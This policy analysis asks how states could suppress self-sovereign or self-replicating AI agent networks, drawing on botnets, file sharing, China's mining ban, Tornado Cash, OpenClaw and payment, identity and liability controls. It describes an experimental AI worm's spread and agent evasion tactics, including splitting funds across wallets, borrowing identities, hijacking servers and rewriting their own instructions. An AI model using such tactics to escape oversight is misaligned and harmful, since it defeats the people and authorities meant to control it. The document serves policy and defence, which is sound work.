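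The same problem would affect operations against agents. Suppose one raid removes 90 percent of a network whose reproduction number is above 1. If the network doubles every 45 days, it regains its former size in about 150 days. If it doubles every 13 days, it recovers in about six weeks. A government that took two years to prepare each raid could slow such a network but not suppress it. To suppress it, the government would have to remove copies continuously or cut off something the network could not replace.

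### How agents differ from bots

An ordinary bot uses so little electricity and memory that the machine's owner may never notice it, but a company that rents an eight-chip server for $384 a day is likely to notice if it starts running somebody else's agents. Nearly a million owners left Conficker on their computers for six years, but few would leave a rogue agent on such an expensive server once told about it.

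Most botnets would also be poor at running large models. If all 1.3 million XCPE boxes worked at the same rate per box as the 15 TV boxes in Anthropic's test, they would produce about 34,000 tokens per second. Sixteen eight-chip servers could produce about as much while running the far more capable GLM-5.2, if each server handled twenty requests at once. The botnet's real output would be lower, because the boxes are in separate homes with slow connections between them. A swarm like the one Amodei fears might use millions of household devices to relay messages or attack websites, but it would have to run its models mostly on other hardware.

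This gives the authorities a smaller set of machines to look for. The experimental worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* was designed to work this way. Only five of the 33 machines in its test network counted as having a chip that could run the model, and copies of the worm on the other machines were meant to send their requests to those five. If defenders had shut down all five, the remaining copies could not have planned, but any one machine they missed could have kept running the model for the others. In separate trials with real chips, the worm set up a working model and a new copy of itself in 69 percent of 32 attempts.

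Some criminals have already combined an ordinary botnet with a company's AI model. *New x47.c Windows Botnet Weaponizes xAI Grok, AI API Draining* (Arghire, 2026) describes malware that uses Grok, xAI's model, to choose among preset actions. When it chooses actions this way, the botnet is close to design A, because xAI can refuse its requests.

Other differences make agents harder to stop than bots. Sinkholing works because a bot does nothing useful without orders. An agent with its own weights could continue its task and look for another way to reach the others. The remote clean-ups of Emotet and Qakbot also relied on bots obeying whoever controlled their command channel. Police could use the agents' message board to tell them to stop, and some might comply, but others could decide that the message was false.

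Repairs may also protect less against AI agents. Kimwolf relied on one weakness to spread, so fixing it did serious damage to the botnet. The experimental worm could choose a different attack for each target. It also used published information to attack three machines whose flaws had become public only after its model's training ended, and took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. The test machines had no antivirus software or active firewalls, so this success rate is a poor guide to how the worm would perform against well-defended networks. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that isolating infected machines, fixing flaws and revoking stolen passwords would still block the worm's routes.

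Finally, people rebuilt Emotet and Qakbot, and police could at least try to arrest those people. If a network's surviving copies could write new software, rent servers and find new victims themselves, an arrest would not prevent its recovery. Sality's malware could spread without its operator, but it could not adapt to changes in technology, and it slowly died out. A capable agent might be able to update itself.

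## What bans on file sharing, cryptocurrency and self-hosted agents have achieved

A company that finds malware on its servers wants to remove it, but people who share music, mine Bitcoin or run an AI agent at home want to keep the program and may hide it from the authorities. To suppress a network whose owners want to keep it running, a state has to change the behavior of many of them or make the program less useful to them. In 2026 several governments tried to restrict OpenClaw, an AI agent that people install on their own machines. Restrictions on file sharing and cryptocurrency have a longer record.

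### File sharing

Napster, which opened in 1999, let people copy music from one another's computers, but the company's servers held the index of who had which song, so Napster had the weakness of design A. Record companies sued, a US appeals court largely agreed with them in February 2001, and Napster shut down in July to comply with an injunction. Users worldwide lost the service at once, but they went on sharing music. The research firm Webnoize estimated that people downloaded 2.79 billion files through Napster in February, its busiest month, and 3.05 billion through the four leading alternatives in August.

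Some of the alternatives still had a company behind them. LimeWire used Gnutella, a network in which computers pass search requests to one another without a central index, but one firm distributed the LimeWire program and could disable it. In October 2010 a US court ordered the firm to disable it. According to the market research firm NPD, 9 percent of American internet users downloaded music from such networks in the last quarter of 2010, down from 16 percent three years earlier, though part of that fall must have come before the order.

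BitTorrent, released in 2001, is closer to design C. It splits a file into pieces, and everyone who downloads the file passes pieces on to others. Users' programs originally found one another through servers called trackers. Since 2005 the programs have also been able to find one another through a directory they maintain jointly, so a download can continue after its tracker disappears. Most people still look for files on websites such as The Pirate Bay, and courts in many countries have ordered internet providers to block those sites.

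Whether blocking works seems to depend on how many sites a country blocks together. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) examines three rounds of blocking in Britain. When providers blocked only The Pirate Bay in 2012, its users moved to other pirate sites or used VPNs, and legal viewing did not rise. After providers blocked 53 sites in 2014, affected users increased their use of legal subscription services by 7 to 12 percent. An earlier analysis of the 2014 blocks found that these users' total piracy fell by 22 percent, so the blocks slowed file sharing but did not stop it. In the Netherlands, *Baywatch* (Poort, Leenheer and colleagues, 2014) found that blocking The Pirate Bay had no lasting effect on the share of people who downloaded from illegal sources. People can replace one blocked site in a minute, but when 53 are blocked,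 finding an alternative takes enough effort to put some of them off.

The threat of legal action against file sharers had a large but brief effect in Sweden. A law that took effect in April 2009 let copyright holders ask a court for the name behind an internet address. Adermon and Liang (2014) estimated in *Piracy and music sales* that the law reduced internet traffic by 16 percent and raised music sales by 36 percent in the first six months. The effects then almost disappeared, probably because few people faced legal action.

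The American record industry took action against about 35,000 people between 2003 and 2008. If 30 million Americans were sharing files and each case cost its target $4,000, the expected cost of sharing was less than $5 per person over those five years. For someone calmly weighing the two, a fine would have had to be far more likely or far larger to outweigh the value of free music.

Legal streaming probably reduced file sharing more than blocking or lawsuits did. The network equipment firm Sandvine reported that BitTorrent's share of peak internet traffic in North America fell from 31 percent in 2008 to under 5 percent in 2015, while Netflix became the largest single source of traffic. Total traffic was growing fast, so the amount of file sharing fell by much less.

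### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that compete to add the next block of transactions to Bitcoin's blockchain, and the winner receives new bitcoins. Anyone can mine from anywhere, as in design C, and no company can stop others from mining. But mining uses so much electricity that many miners in China had set up large warehouses near coal plants and dams, where officials could easily find them.

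In May 2021 a committee of China's State Council called for a crackdown on cryptocurrency mining. Over the next few weeks, provinces ordered mines to close and power companies cut off their electricity. In September the national authorities declared all cryptocurrency trading illegal and ordered the remaining mines to close gradually.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance uses the internet addresses of machines in several mining pools (groups of miners who share their winnings) to estimate where mining takes place. The last figure below comes from Hashrate Index, a mining data service.

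| Date | China's share of world mining |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | about 75% |
| April 2021 | 46% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22% |
| January 2022 | 21% |
| October 2025 | 14% |

The figure of zero is almost certainly too low. Cambridge's researchers thought that many miners had used foreign addresses to hide their location that summer and became less careful once the immediate danger had passed. But hiding cannot explain why total mining power worldwide, which anyone can estimate from the blockchain, fell from about 180 exahashes (quintillion calculations) a second in mid-May to below 90 in early July. Most of the Chinese machines had stopped.

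Many Chinese miners then moved abroad. The American share of world mining rose from 17 percent in April 2021 to 38 percent in January 2022, and by December 2021 total world mining had returned to its earlier peak. China had nearly suppressed mining at home for a few months and slowed it worldwide for about half a year.

China's ban did not keep the number of miners in the country near zero. In November 2025 Reuters reported that cheap power and surplus data-centre capacity were drawing miners back, and the data firm CryptoQuant put China's share of world mining power at 15 to 20 percent. World mining power had grown so much by then that even a 14 percent share meant roughly 150 exahashes a second, about twice what China had in April 2021. Newer machines each do more calculations, so China may well have had fewer machines than before the ban.

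Bitcoin's design also helped the network recover. The software adjusts the difficulty of the calculations about every two weeks to keep the average pace at one block every ten minutes. If half of the machines go offline, the difficulty eventually falls and each remaining machine earns twice as many bitcoins as before. In July 2021 the difficulty fell by 28 percent, the largest drop in Bitcoin's history, which made mining much more profitable for miners outside China.

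Something similar might happen with agents that compete for the same paid work. If competition keeps their pay close to their running costs, as Dean Ball expects, removing half of them would leave more work for the rest, and the extra income could pay for replacements. These could also arrive sooner than they did in mining, because miners had to ship machines across oceans and find new power contracts, while an agent's weights can be moved to a rented server within hours.

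### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash takes deposits of fixed sizes into a common pool. A depositor later withdraws the same amount to a new address by giving a cryptographic proof that they are owed the money, without revealing which deposit was theirs. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to alter the main pools, and every full copy of the Ethereum blockchain contains the program. Nobody can delete it unless the people who maintain the blockchain agree.

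In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a program that hides the source of cryptocurrency payments, and barred Americans from dealing with it. The Treasury said criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used it to launder more than $7 billion. GitHub removed the code, the project's website went offline, and companies that connect ordinary users to Ethereum blocked requests to the program. The analysis firm Chainalysis found that inflows fell by 68 percent in the next 30 days. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee et al., 2024), a study by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that the number and variety of transactions stayed lower but that Ethereum continued to process them.

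Many of the people who assemble Ethereum's blocks did refuse Tornado Cash transactions. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so if a share *c* of blocks comes from people who refuse, a transaction waits on average

12 / (1 − *c*) seconds

for a block whose maker accepts it. Wahrstätter, Ernstberger and colleagues (2023), in *Blockchain Censorship*, found that 46 percent of blocks came from makers who meant to comply with the sanctions. The formula then gives a wait of 22 seconds, 85 percent longer than normal, which is also the average delay they measured. On one day in November 2022 the share reached 79 percent, according to the tracking site MEV Watch, and the wait would have been under a minute. Allen and colleagues call this property censorship resistance: a blockchain stays available even if an adversary controls some of the computers that validate it. To block the program altogether,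 the United States would have needed every block maker in the world to refuse.

The sanctions therefore mainly deterred people who wanted to obey American law or to be able to spend the money afterwards. Tornado Cash also became less useful to everyone else, because depositors are easier to trace when there are fewer of them in the pool. Its use partly recovered while the sanctions were still in force. Flipside, a data firm, counted about $1.9 billion in deposits in the first half of 2024, more than in all of 2023, though the rising price of Ethereum's currency accounts for some of the increase.

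In November 2024 a US appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by sanctioning the Tornado Cash program. The sanctions law covers property, and the judges held that a program nobody can own, alter or withhold from others is not property. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025. Prosecutors had more success with the developers. A Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev, and in August 2025 an American jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions. A third developer, Roman Semenov, was still at large. The program kept running throughout, so the United States had slowed the network but not suppressed it, even at home.

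### OpenClaw and Moltbook

OpenClaw is an open-source harness that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger published in November 2025. Users install it, connect it to an AI model of their choice and give it instructions through a messaging app, according to The Star's *Hong Kong warns govt departments not to install AI tool OpenClaw* (2026). By April 2026 it had a claimed user base of more than three million, according to Khaleej Times' *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats* (2026).

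Nobody can recall the software from all those machines, but many of the agents are much easier to stop than "self-hosted" suggests. An installation that calls Claude or ChatGPT belongs to design A, even if it runs on a home computer, and the company that provides the model can also raise the price. Anthropic has already made Claude Code subscribers pay extra to use the service with OpenClaw, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's platform economy is an AI deployment engine* (2026). Only an installation that runs open weights on the owner's own hardware belongs to design C.

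#### Whom the restrictions bound

China went furthest, but its bans applied mainly to the state's own staff. On 5 February its industry ministry warned users to check what their agents could access and whether strangers could reach them over the internet (CGTN, 2026). In early March, government agencies and state-owned firms, including the largest banks, received stricter instructions. According to *China restricts govt use of OpenClaw AI apps over security concerns* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by ThePrint, some notices banned OpenClaw on office computers and on personal phones using the company's network, while others required only prior approval. Several organisations had to report existing installations for checks and possible removal, and one person said that the ban extended to the families of military personnel.

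Private firms and ordinary users remained free to run OpenClaw. Yicai Global's *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw* reports that banks kept agents off their networks while some brokerages tried them for research. Chinese authorities wanted people to use agents, though not on machines that held state secrets, and local governments in cities including Shenzhen and Wuxi were offering subsidies worth millions of yuan to companies that built on OpenClaw.

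Official draft guidelines in late March then advised everyone else to run OpenClaw in a protected cloud environment, away from everyday devices, according to Freshfields' *Agentic AI security risks*. People who took this advice would have moved their agents from homes and offices to a few cloud firms that the Chinese government can command, changing something like design C into design B. The national framework of 8 May lets regulators require registration, testing and recalls for agents in sensitive sectors, but leaves entertainment and office work largely to self-regulation, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026).

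Hong Kong told all government bureaus and departments not to install OpenClaw (RTHK's *IT chief urges caution over OpenClaw security risks* (2026)). In South Korea the restrictions came from companies. *AI Freely Controls Computers* (Seo, 2026) reports that Naver, Kakao and Danggeun barred employees from using OpenClaw at work. The Dutch data protection authority issued a formal warning on 12 February, according to PPC Land (2026), but did not prohibit anything.

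#### What happened to the number of installations

No reliable data series shows the number of installations before and after these measures. Scanners detect only agents reachable from the internet, and their counts differ widely. The table combines figures from Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026), Zhao's *China's cybersecurity agency issues warning on AI agent OpenClaw* (2026), the Council on Foreign Relations, *ASTELD* (2026) and *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026), from the security blog CyberDesserts.

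| Date in 2026 | Who counted | Installations visible online |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | over 21,000 worldwide |
| February | SecurityScorecard | 135,000 worldwide |
| 13 March | A centre under China's police ministry | over 200,000 worldwide, about 23,000 in China |
| Mid-March | SecurityScorecard | 85,000 in China, 48,900 in the United States |
| Late March | Live checks cited in *ASTELD* | about 500,000 worldwide |
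| 31 March | Censys | 63,070 worldwide |

CyberDesserts compares SecurityScorecard's February count with the Censys count of 31 March and concludes that exposure fell by 53 percent. The two firms use similar methods, but Censys's own counts tripled over two months. Even a real fall would not show that owners had removed their agents, because an owner who follows the official advice and closes the agent's public connection disappears from the scan while the agent keeps running. About half of the installations that Censys found on 31 March were hosted on the Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu clouds, so commercial use in China continued after the notices of early March.

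Some owners removed OpenClaw. The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* (2026) reports that people on Chinese resale sites were charging to uninstall it, weeks after others had charged to install it.

Capelouto's *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (2026) reports that by September the United States had more OpenClaw installations than China. The restrictions may have contributed, but interest was fading more generally. Xiong and Zhang's *After the Party* (2026) examines OpenClaw's public registry of skills, which are sets of instructions that users can add to their agents. The number of visible skills nearly doubled in 91 days, but by the end of the study new listings and work on the core software had both fallen from their spring peaks. Tencent will close QClaw, its own version of the agent, on 24 December, citing "business adjustments"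 (TechNode, *Tencent's QClaw to stop operating on December 24*, 2026).

QClaw's users will all lose the service at midnight, but anyone who installed the open-source version, OpenClaw, can keep running it as long as some model works with it. The American order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June showed how precisely a government can control access to a served model. Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that the government lifted its restrictions after 18 days, and that Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to American organisations the government had approved. No authority could have switched OpenClaw off and then restored it only to selected users.

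#### Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum where OpenClaw agents post messages and people can only watch, opened in January 2026 and had about 1.5 million registered accounts in its first week. Only about 17,000 people were behind those accounts, an average of 88 each, according to the security firm Wiz, which found that the site had left its database exposed. One person could register many agents with a short script, so the forum looked like a larger and more independent society of agents than it was.

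A state that wanted to influence the agents on Moltbook would therefore have needed to persuade thousands of people rather than millions. The forum was also a chokepoint because it ran on one company's website. Closing it would have removed the agents' most popular meeting place without stopping any of them, and their owners could have sent them to another site the same day.

### Where bans worked

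Authorities had the most immediate effect when they acted against something large and easy to find, such as Napster's index, the mining warehouses or the companies that connected people to Tornado Cash. What remained was usually smaller, better hidden or more widely distributed. A ban can therefore push a network from design A towards design C, which makes it harder for the next government to control. LimeWire is a partial exception, because the court's order seems to have reduced file sharing even though other programs could use the same network.

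Effects also tended to fade once enforcement eased, as with Swedish file sharers and Chinese cryptocurrency miners. They lasted longer when the state made the program less useful and so did not have to keep frightening individual owners. This happened when 53 websites were blocked in Britain and when Tornado Cash's pool of depositors shrank.

Offering a substitute may work better than either. Streaming drew people away from BitTorrent. *Raising a Lobster* (Shiv Nadar University, 2026) reports that Chinese firms launched versions of OpenClaw that use state-approved models and keep the data in China. People who switch to these versions move voluntarily into design A, where the government can reach them through the company.

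### Networks without an owner to deter

A person will generally go on running a banned program while its value to them, *v*, is greater than the expected punishment plus the extra trouble of getting around the ban:

*v* > *q* × *F* + *c*

Here *q* is the chance of punishment, *F* is its severity and *c* is the extra trouble involved. Of a state's three usual methods, lawsuits raise *q*, prison sentences raise *F* and site blocking raises *c*. A legal substitute lowers *v* because it gives the owner some of what the banned program offers.

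The state cannot imprison a self-sovereign agent, so *F* is close to zero unless the state can take the agent's money or machines. Legal alternatives such as streaming services will not draw it away either. Blocking still raises *c*, but by less than it would for a person.

How much a ban lowers the reproduction number, *R*, depends on whether people install the copies. Suppose *R* is 2.5, as for copies abroad in the earlier model. If people install nine-tenths of new copies and a ban deters 80 percent of them, *R* falls to 2.5 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.7, and the network shrinks. If the copies install themselves on hijacked machines, the same ban leaves *R* at 2.5, and the state has to find and remove them faster.

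Networks of people also shrink when members get bored. Interest in OpenClaw fell within months without a general ban in any of the countries described here, because it depended on owners staying interested and, in many cases, continuing to pay for a model. Agents that paid for their own operation would not decline because owners lost interest, but they could still run out of money.

When an agent runs on a hijacked server, the server's owner has reason to report it and wipe the machine, which helps the state. Chinese officials found Bitcoin mines by their electricity use, but finding machines that run agents this way would be harder, because a server full of AI chips has many lawful uses, unlike a mining machine, which can only mine Bitcoin.

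Some proposals for governing agents require each agent to have an owner. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) describes an economy of agents on a blockchain in which every agent is traceable to a responsible person, who receives its rewards and penalties. The paper assumes that most owners are reasonable and will correct an agent that costs them money. The system can also freeze suspicious work automatically, but only for agents that have joined it, and an agent with no owner could not join.

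According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts consider American fears of uncontrollable agents overstated, because people can still impose compute quotas, credit ceilings, access permissions and shutdowns. These limits do not depend on deterring anyone. This reasoning holds for an agent on a Tencent server, where Tencent can set the quota, but an agent on a hijacked computer is limited only by the machine's capacity until the owner notices.

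## Control through payments, identity and legal responsibility

An agent that rents its own machines has to keep paying for them, and most ways of paying go through a company that some state can command. If banks, exchanges and payment firms all refused an agent's money, the agent would lose its compute even if no one found the machine it ran on. This could work against design B and copies in design C that rent permissionless compute. It would not affect copies on hijacked computers, because the victims pay for the electricity.

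An agent that has savings *S*, daily costs *c* and can still collect a daily income *y* lasts *S*/(*c* − *y*) days. Suppose it has saved $1,200, spends $40 a day and used to earn $50 a day. If the authorities block half of its income, it lasts 80 days, and if they block all of it, 30 days. If they also freeze its savings, it stops when its next rent payment is due.

### Where a state can stop the money

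| Who handles the money | What a state can order | How an agent might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Online labour platform | Close the account and withhold pay | Find private customers |
| Bank or card company | Refuse the account or payment | Use an account in a person's name |
| Stablecoin issuer | Freeze the tokens at an address | Swap them for bitcoin or ether first |
| Cryptocurrency exchange | Identify customers and block withdrawals | Trade directly with another wallet |
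| Blockchain's block makers | Leave out the agent's payments | Wait for a block maker elsewhere |
| Seller of compute | Refuse money from listed wallets | Buy from a seller abroad |

Stablecoins are cryptocurrency tokens that a company issues and promises to exchange for ordinary money, usually one dollar each. They suit agents because their value is steady and a program needs only a secret key to spend them. But they are much easier to freeze than bitcoin. The issuer controls a blacklist inside the program that records who owns the tokens (Daodu, 2026, *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*). Once an address is on the list, nobody can move the tokens it holds, even with the right key. Two companies, Tether and Circle, issue 86 percent of all stablecoins in circulation, according to Weeks and Kharif (2026, *Behind Binance Hack, a Reckoning Over Who Controls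 Crypto*).

#### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Investigators blame North Korea. At the request of Binance and the US government, Tether froze more than $1.5 billion in 30 minutes, and Circle froze $1.1 billion. A council with emergency powers over Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, froze about $19 million in ether.

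The thieves moved most of the money in about 20 minutes, according to Reuters' *Binance freezes assets after $6.3 bil. heist, crypto industry's biggest* (2026). Companies and authorities had frozen $2.85 billion, or 45 percent of the stolen money, according to the analysis firm Elliptic, cited in Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026). (*US authorities freeze billions in stolen Binance crypto* (Sinkewicz, 2026) credits American authorities with freezing more than $2.7 billion, presumably mostly the same money.) Another $2.35 billion was still in the attackers' wallets. The attackers had sent $149 million in bitcoin through coinjoins, which combine many people's payments so that observers cannot tell who paid whom. IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets* (2026) puts the stolen bitcoin and ether, which have no issuer to freeze them, at about $2.4 billion.

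Escaping a freeze can be expensive. In one set of trades, the thieves swapped $325 million of Tether's stablecoin for about $285 million in ether, a loss of 12 percent (crypto research regulation lab, 2026, *Binance’s $6.4 billion hack*). At that rate, an agent earning $50 a day would have about $44 left, enough to cover $40 in daily costs, but one earning $45 would fall just short. But an agent swapping $50 at a quiet moment would normally lose a much smaller percentage than thieves swapping hundreds of millions in a hurry.

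#### Routine freezes

According to the security firm BlockSec, whose figures Unlock-bc reports, Tether blacklisted 4,163 addresses in 2025, freezing about $1.26 billion, and only 3.6 percent of blacklisted addresses later came off the list. By April 2026, Tether had frozen $4.4 billion in total, including $2.1 billion connected with US law enforcement (FXStreet, 2026). In November, *테더·트론·체이널리시스, 신고 기다리지 않고 트론 USDT 범죄자금 선제 동결한다* (채, 2026) put the total at over $7 billion.

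The wallets frozen in 2025 held about $300,000 each on average. An agent network could spread its money across thousands of wallets holding a few hundred dollars each, since creating an address is free. Tether blacklisted about 11 addresses a day, and a program can create that many in a second.

The speed of a freeze depends partly on the issuer's policy. Circle used to wait for a court order, by which time the money could be gone. *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, by the law firm EMM Legal, reports that Tether often acts on a police request before formal proceedings, and sometimes on its own analysis of suspicious transactions. In November, Tether announced a task force with the Tron blockchain and the analysis firm Chainalysis to freeze criminals' tokens before anyone reports them, but it has no verified results yet. Faster freezes also catch more innocent people. Daodu warns that an issuer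 can blacklist someone who unknowingly accepted stolen tokens in a private trade, and an agent network could exploit this by sending stolen tokens to thousands of strangers.

The amount of money moving outside these checks is hard to measure because a blockchain records addresses but not their owners. Chainalysis estimated that addresses tied to crime or sanctions received at least $154 billion in 2025, but that figure leaves out the many unidentified users who are law-abiding. ForkLog put stablecoin transfers at $10.5 trillion in January 2026. A network of 100,000 agents spending $40 a day each would account for about one dollar in every 88,000 of that total. Investigators would be unlikely to notice it from the amounts alone, and would do better to start with compute sellers' wallets and trace who paid them.

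The United States has more of this power than any other country. Circle is an American company. Tether is based in El Salvador but keeps most of its reserves in US government debt, which gives the US government leverage over it. The GENIUS Act, a 2025 law that takes effect by January 2027, requires stablecoin issuers to be able to freeze tokens when lawfully ordered to. Foreign issuers must be able to do the same if they want American exchanges to offer their tokens. The US government could therefore slow an agent network's spending in every country, at least while the network used dollar stablecoins. Most other governments would have to ask the issuers for help.

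### Giving agents an identity

A freeze is useful only if the authorities know which wallets belong to rogue agents. In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball proposes that every agent have a persistent identifier, like a Social Security number. It would show anyone dealing with the agent which person or firm it worked for, or that it was self-sovereign, meaning it had no owner. If a self-sovereign agent committed a crime, it would go on a blacklist, businesses would refuse to deal with it, and the authorities could freeze its assets. Those that obeyed the law could trade, though Ball would make it hard for them to buy houses or operate machinery such as bulldozers.

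It is unclear what the identifier should be attached to. A group of legal scholars quoted in Hu and Rong's May 2026 paper observes that AIs "can copy, split, merge, swarm, and vanish at will". If each running copy had its own identifier, a network could abandon a blacklisted copy and register another. This would be more expensive if registration required a deposit that the agent would lose after a crime.

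Ball also considers attaching the identifier to the model, so that if agents running a model committed enough crimes, all self-sovereign agents running it would be blacklisted. He thinks this might encourage the AI agents that will soon do most AI research to make their successors behave well. But it would punish agents that had done nothing wrong, and somebody could evade the blacklist by slightly altering an open-weight model and presenting it as a new one.

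Hu and Rong object that someone has to assign identifiers, and nobody does this for agents that anonymous people launch on permissionless infrastructure. The objection is weaker if sellers must refuse any agent without an identifier, because such agents would then have trouble buying compute. But sellers would also have to distinguish unregistered agents from people, and Ball accepts that people would need identifiers too.

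#### Standards and laws in 2026

Little of this exists yet. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026) calls basic identity verification for agents "necessary and yet unbuilt". It notes that Google's Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for messages between agents, secures the connection but does not reveal who built the other agent or which model it runs. It asks the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to help develop open standards. The US standards agency NIST had published a concept paper on agent identity in February, mainly about agents that companies use themselves. In August, Reid and colleagues still listed agent identity standards among the gaps.

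Payment companies have built systems for agents that act for a customer. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, lets an online shop check that Visa has approved a shopping agent. By contrast, Coinbase's x402 standard, also from 2025, lets a program pay for a web service in stablecoins without opening an account, so an agent may not have to identify itself to the seller, though its tokens can still be frozen.

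Existing laws mostly identify people and companies:

- **China.** Apart from the May framework's registration rules for sensitive sectors, internet services have had to check their users' real names since 2017, so an agent's account should lead back to a person.
- **European Union.** Since August 2026, the AI Act has required AI systems that deal directly with people to make clear that they are AI, but not who owns them. Cryptocurrency firms must identify their customers. When a customer moves more than €1,000 to or from a wallet they say is their own, the firm must check that it is. From July 2027, these firms may not offer anonymous accounts.
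- **United States.** Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges must identify their customers. An agent that holds its own key and trades directly with other wallets is nobody's customer, so these checks miss it.

#### Stolen and borrowed identities

Criminals get through even where companies check identities. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) found that a Binance address linked to a money launderer for Mexico's Sinaloa cartel had received more than $700,000, nearly all of it from accounts at Coinbase, an American exchange. Fortune (2025) reports that North Koreans have taken jobs at cryptocurrency companies by using AI to pose as workers in other countries.

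An agent could also pay a person to help. In July 2025, an American court sentenced an Arizona woman to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Koreans pose as American remote workers. She kept their employers' laptops running in her home so that the workers appeared to be there. The scheme used 68 stolen identities and deceived more than 300 companies. Her sentence might deter people from doing the same for an agent, but only if they knew or suspected that they were helping one.

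Identity checks can still reduce an agent's profits. If a borrowed identity costs $200 and the agent makes $10 a day after other expenses, the account opened with it has to last 20 days to recover that cost. If a state found and closed such accounts within two weeks, the agent would lose money on each one.

#### The privacy objection

A system that traced every agent to a person would also record much of what people did online. Ball wants to protect anonymous speech. For example, a social media site could check that a user was human without learning who they were. But he would not let anyone access large amounts of compute or order synthetic DNA anonymously. He also doubts that Americans would trust a federal identification scheme.

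They would have some reason for their distrust. Coinbase disclosed in May 2025 that criminals had bribed its support contractors to copy the data of nearly 70,000 customers, including images of identity documents. Criminals, and perhaps agents, can use such stolen identities to pass other companies' checks. The World Bank has estimated that 850 million people have no official proof of identity, and a strict system could shut them out of online work.

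Governments can also misuse payment controls. In February 2022, Canadian banks froze more than 200 accounts connected with protests by truck drivers, under emergency powers. A federal judge later ruled that the government had not been justified in using those powers. A blacklist for agents would need an appeals process, especially if blocking an agent might also block the payments of the person linked to its identifier.

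### Who is responsible when nobody is in charge

Hu and Rong argue in a February 2026 paper that responsibility for a self-sovereign agent is spread among its designers, infrastructure providers, those who govern the blockchain, and those who invest in the agent. If such an agent extorted money from a hospital and investigators could not find who launched it, each of these groups would have some reason to deny responsibility. The model's developer would not have chosen the target, for example, and someone who bought the agent's token would only have made an investment.

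The political theorist Dennis Thompson called a similar difficulty in large organisations the "problem of many hands". An organisation usually has a head who can order everyone to stop, but the people and companies that support a self-sovereign agent may be strangers with no common superior. Hu and Rong argue that none of them can do what a regulator asks.

They overstate this for blockchains. They write that block makers cannot leave out particular transactions without breaking the rules and paying penalties, but at one point nearly half of Ethereum's blocks came from makers who meant to exclude Tornado Cash transactions. Arbitrum's council also froze stolen ether in October. One block maker cannot stop an agent, but on some networks a small group can freeze its money.

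A court could also order a machine's owner to disconnect it, a compute marketplace to stop matching the agent with machines, or an exchange to reveal who had opened an account. If investigators found the person who launched the agent, the court could make that person pay damages and hand over any keys they had kept. Since January 2026, California law has barred people who develop, modify or use an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

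Courts can sometimes act without a named defendant. American prosecutors can bring a forfeiture case against the money itself, as they did in 2020 against 280 cryptocurrency accounts tied to North Korean thefts. Hu and Rong note that courts have allowed people to serve legal papers on anonymous wallet holders by sending them a digital token, though this doesn't reveal who they are. Even a judgment is not always enough to obtain the money. Tether could freeze the agent's stablecoins, but if the agent held bitcoin and kept the key in a sealed chip, a court could declare the money forfeit and still be unable to move it.

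#### Proposals for agents with no responsible party

The legal scholars quoted earlier, Arbel and his co-authors, propose the "Algorithmic Corporation", or A-corp, a company that AIs run and people own. Victims could sue the company. Hu and Rong object that its owners might be unable to stop the agents even after losing the case. The table compares the A-corp with Ball's register, Hu and Rong's own proposal, and AgentCity, the blockchain economy in which every agent has a responsible person.

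| Proposal | Who answers for the agent | What follows a crime | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's register | The agent | Blacklisting and frozen assets | It may register again under another identity |
| A-corp | The company and its owners | The company pays damages | The owners may be unable to stop the agent |
| AgentCity | A responsible person | The person pays, and the system freezes suspicious work | An agent with no owner cannot join |
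| Rules built into infrastructure | The builders of the infrastructure | The software blocks forbidden actions | The agent can move elsewhere |

Only the A-corp and AgentCity put someone's own money at stake. Both would work best for agents whose owners wanted to be found. An agent released anonymously would have to find an owner before it could use either system, and few people would take on the liability without being paid.

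### Ban or register

Ball argues for registering lawful self-sovereign agents rather than banning them. A registered agent with steady work has income and savings to lose, so the threat of blacklisting might influence it. An agent shut out of lawful work by a ban would have much less to lose by turning to crime. A register would also show the authorities how many such agents existed and where they bought compute, while a ban would give the agents a reason to hide. Ball also expects some agents to do useful work very cheaply.

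The first argument for a ban is that lawful income pays for new copies just as well as stolen money does, so every profitable agent that a state admits can raise the network's reproduction number. A network might obey the law for years while it spread, then become dangerous after its agents changed their own instructions. By then it would be far harder to suppress, and if it caused billions of dollars in damage, the victims could claim only what was in its wallets.

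A ban would also be simpler to enforce. A cloud firm would only have to establish whether an account had a responsible person behind it. Under Ball's system, somebody would also have to judge which agents had broken the law, perhaps across thousands of copies in several countries. If a ban made it a crime to release self-sovereign agents, it could also deter the people Ball has met who intend to do so, whereas a register would let those agents earn money legally.

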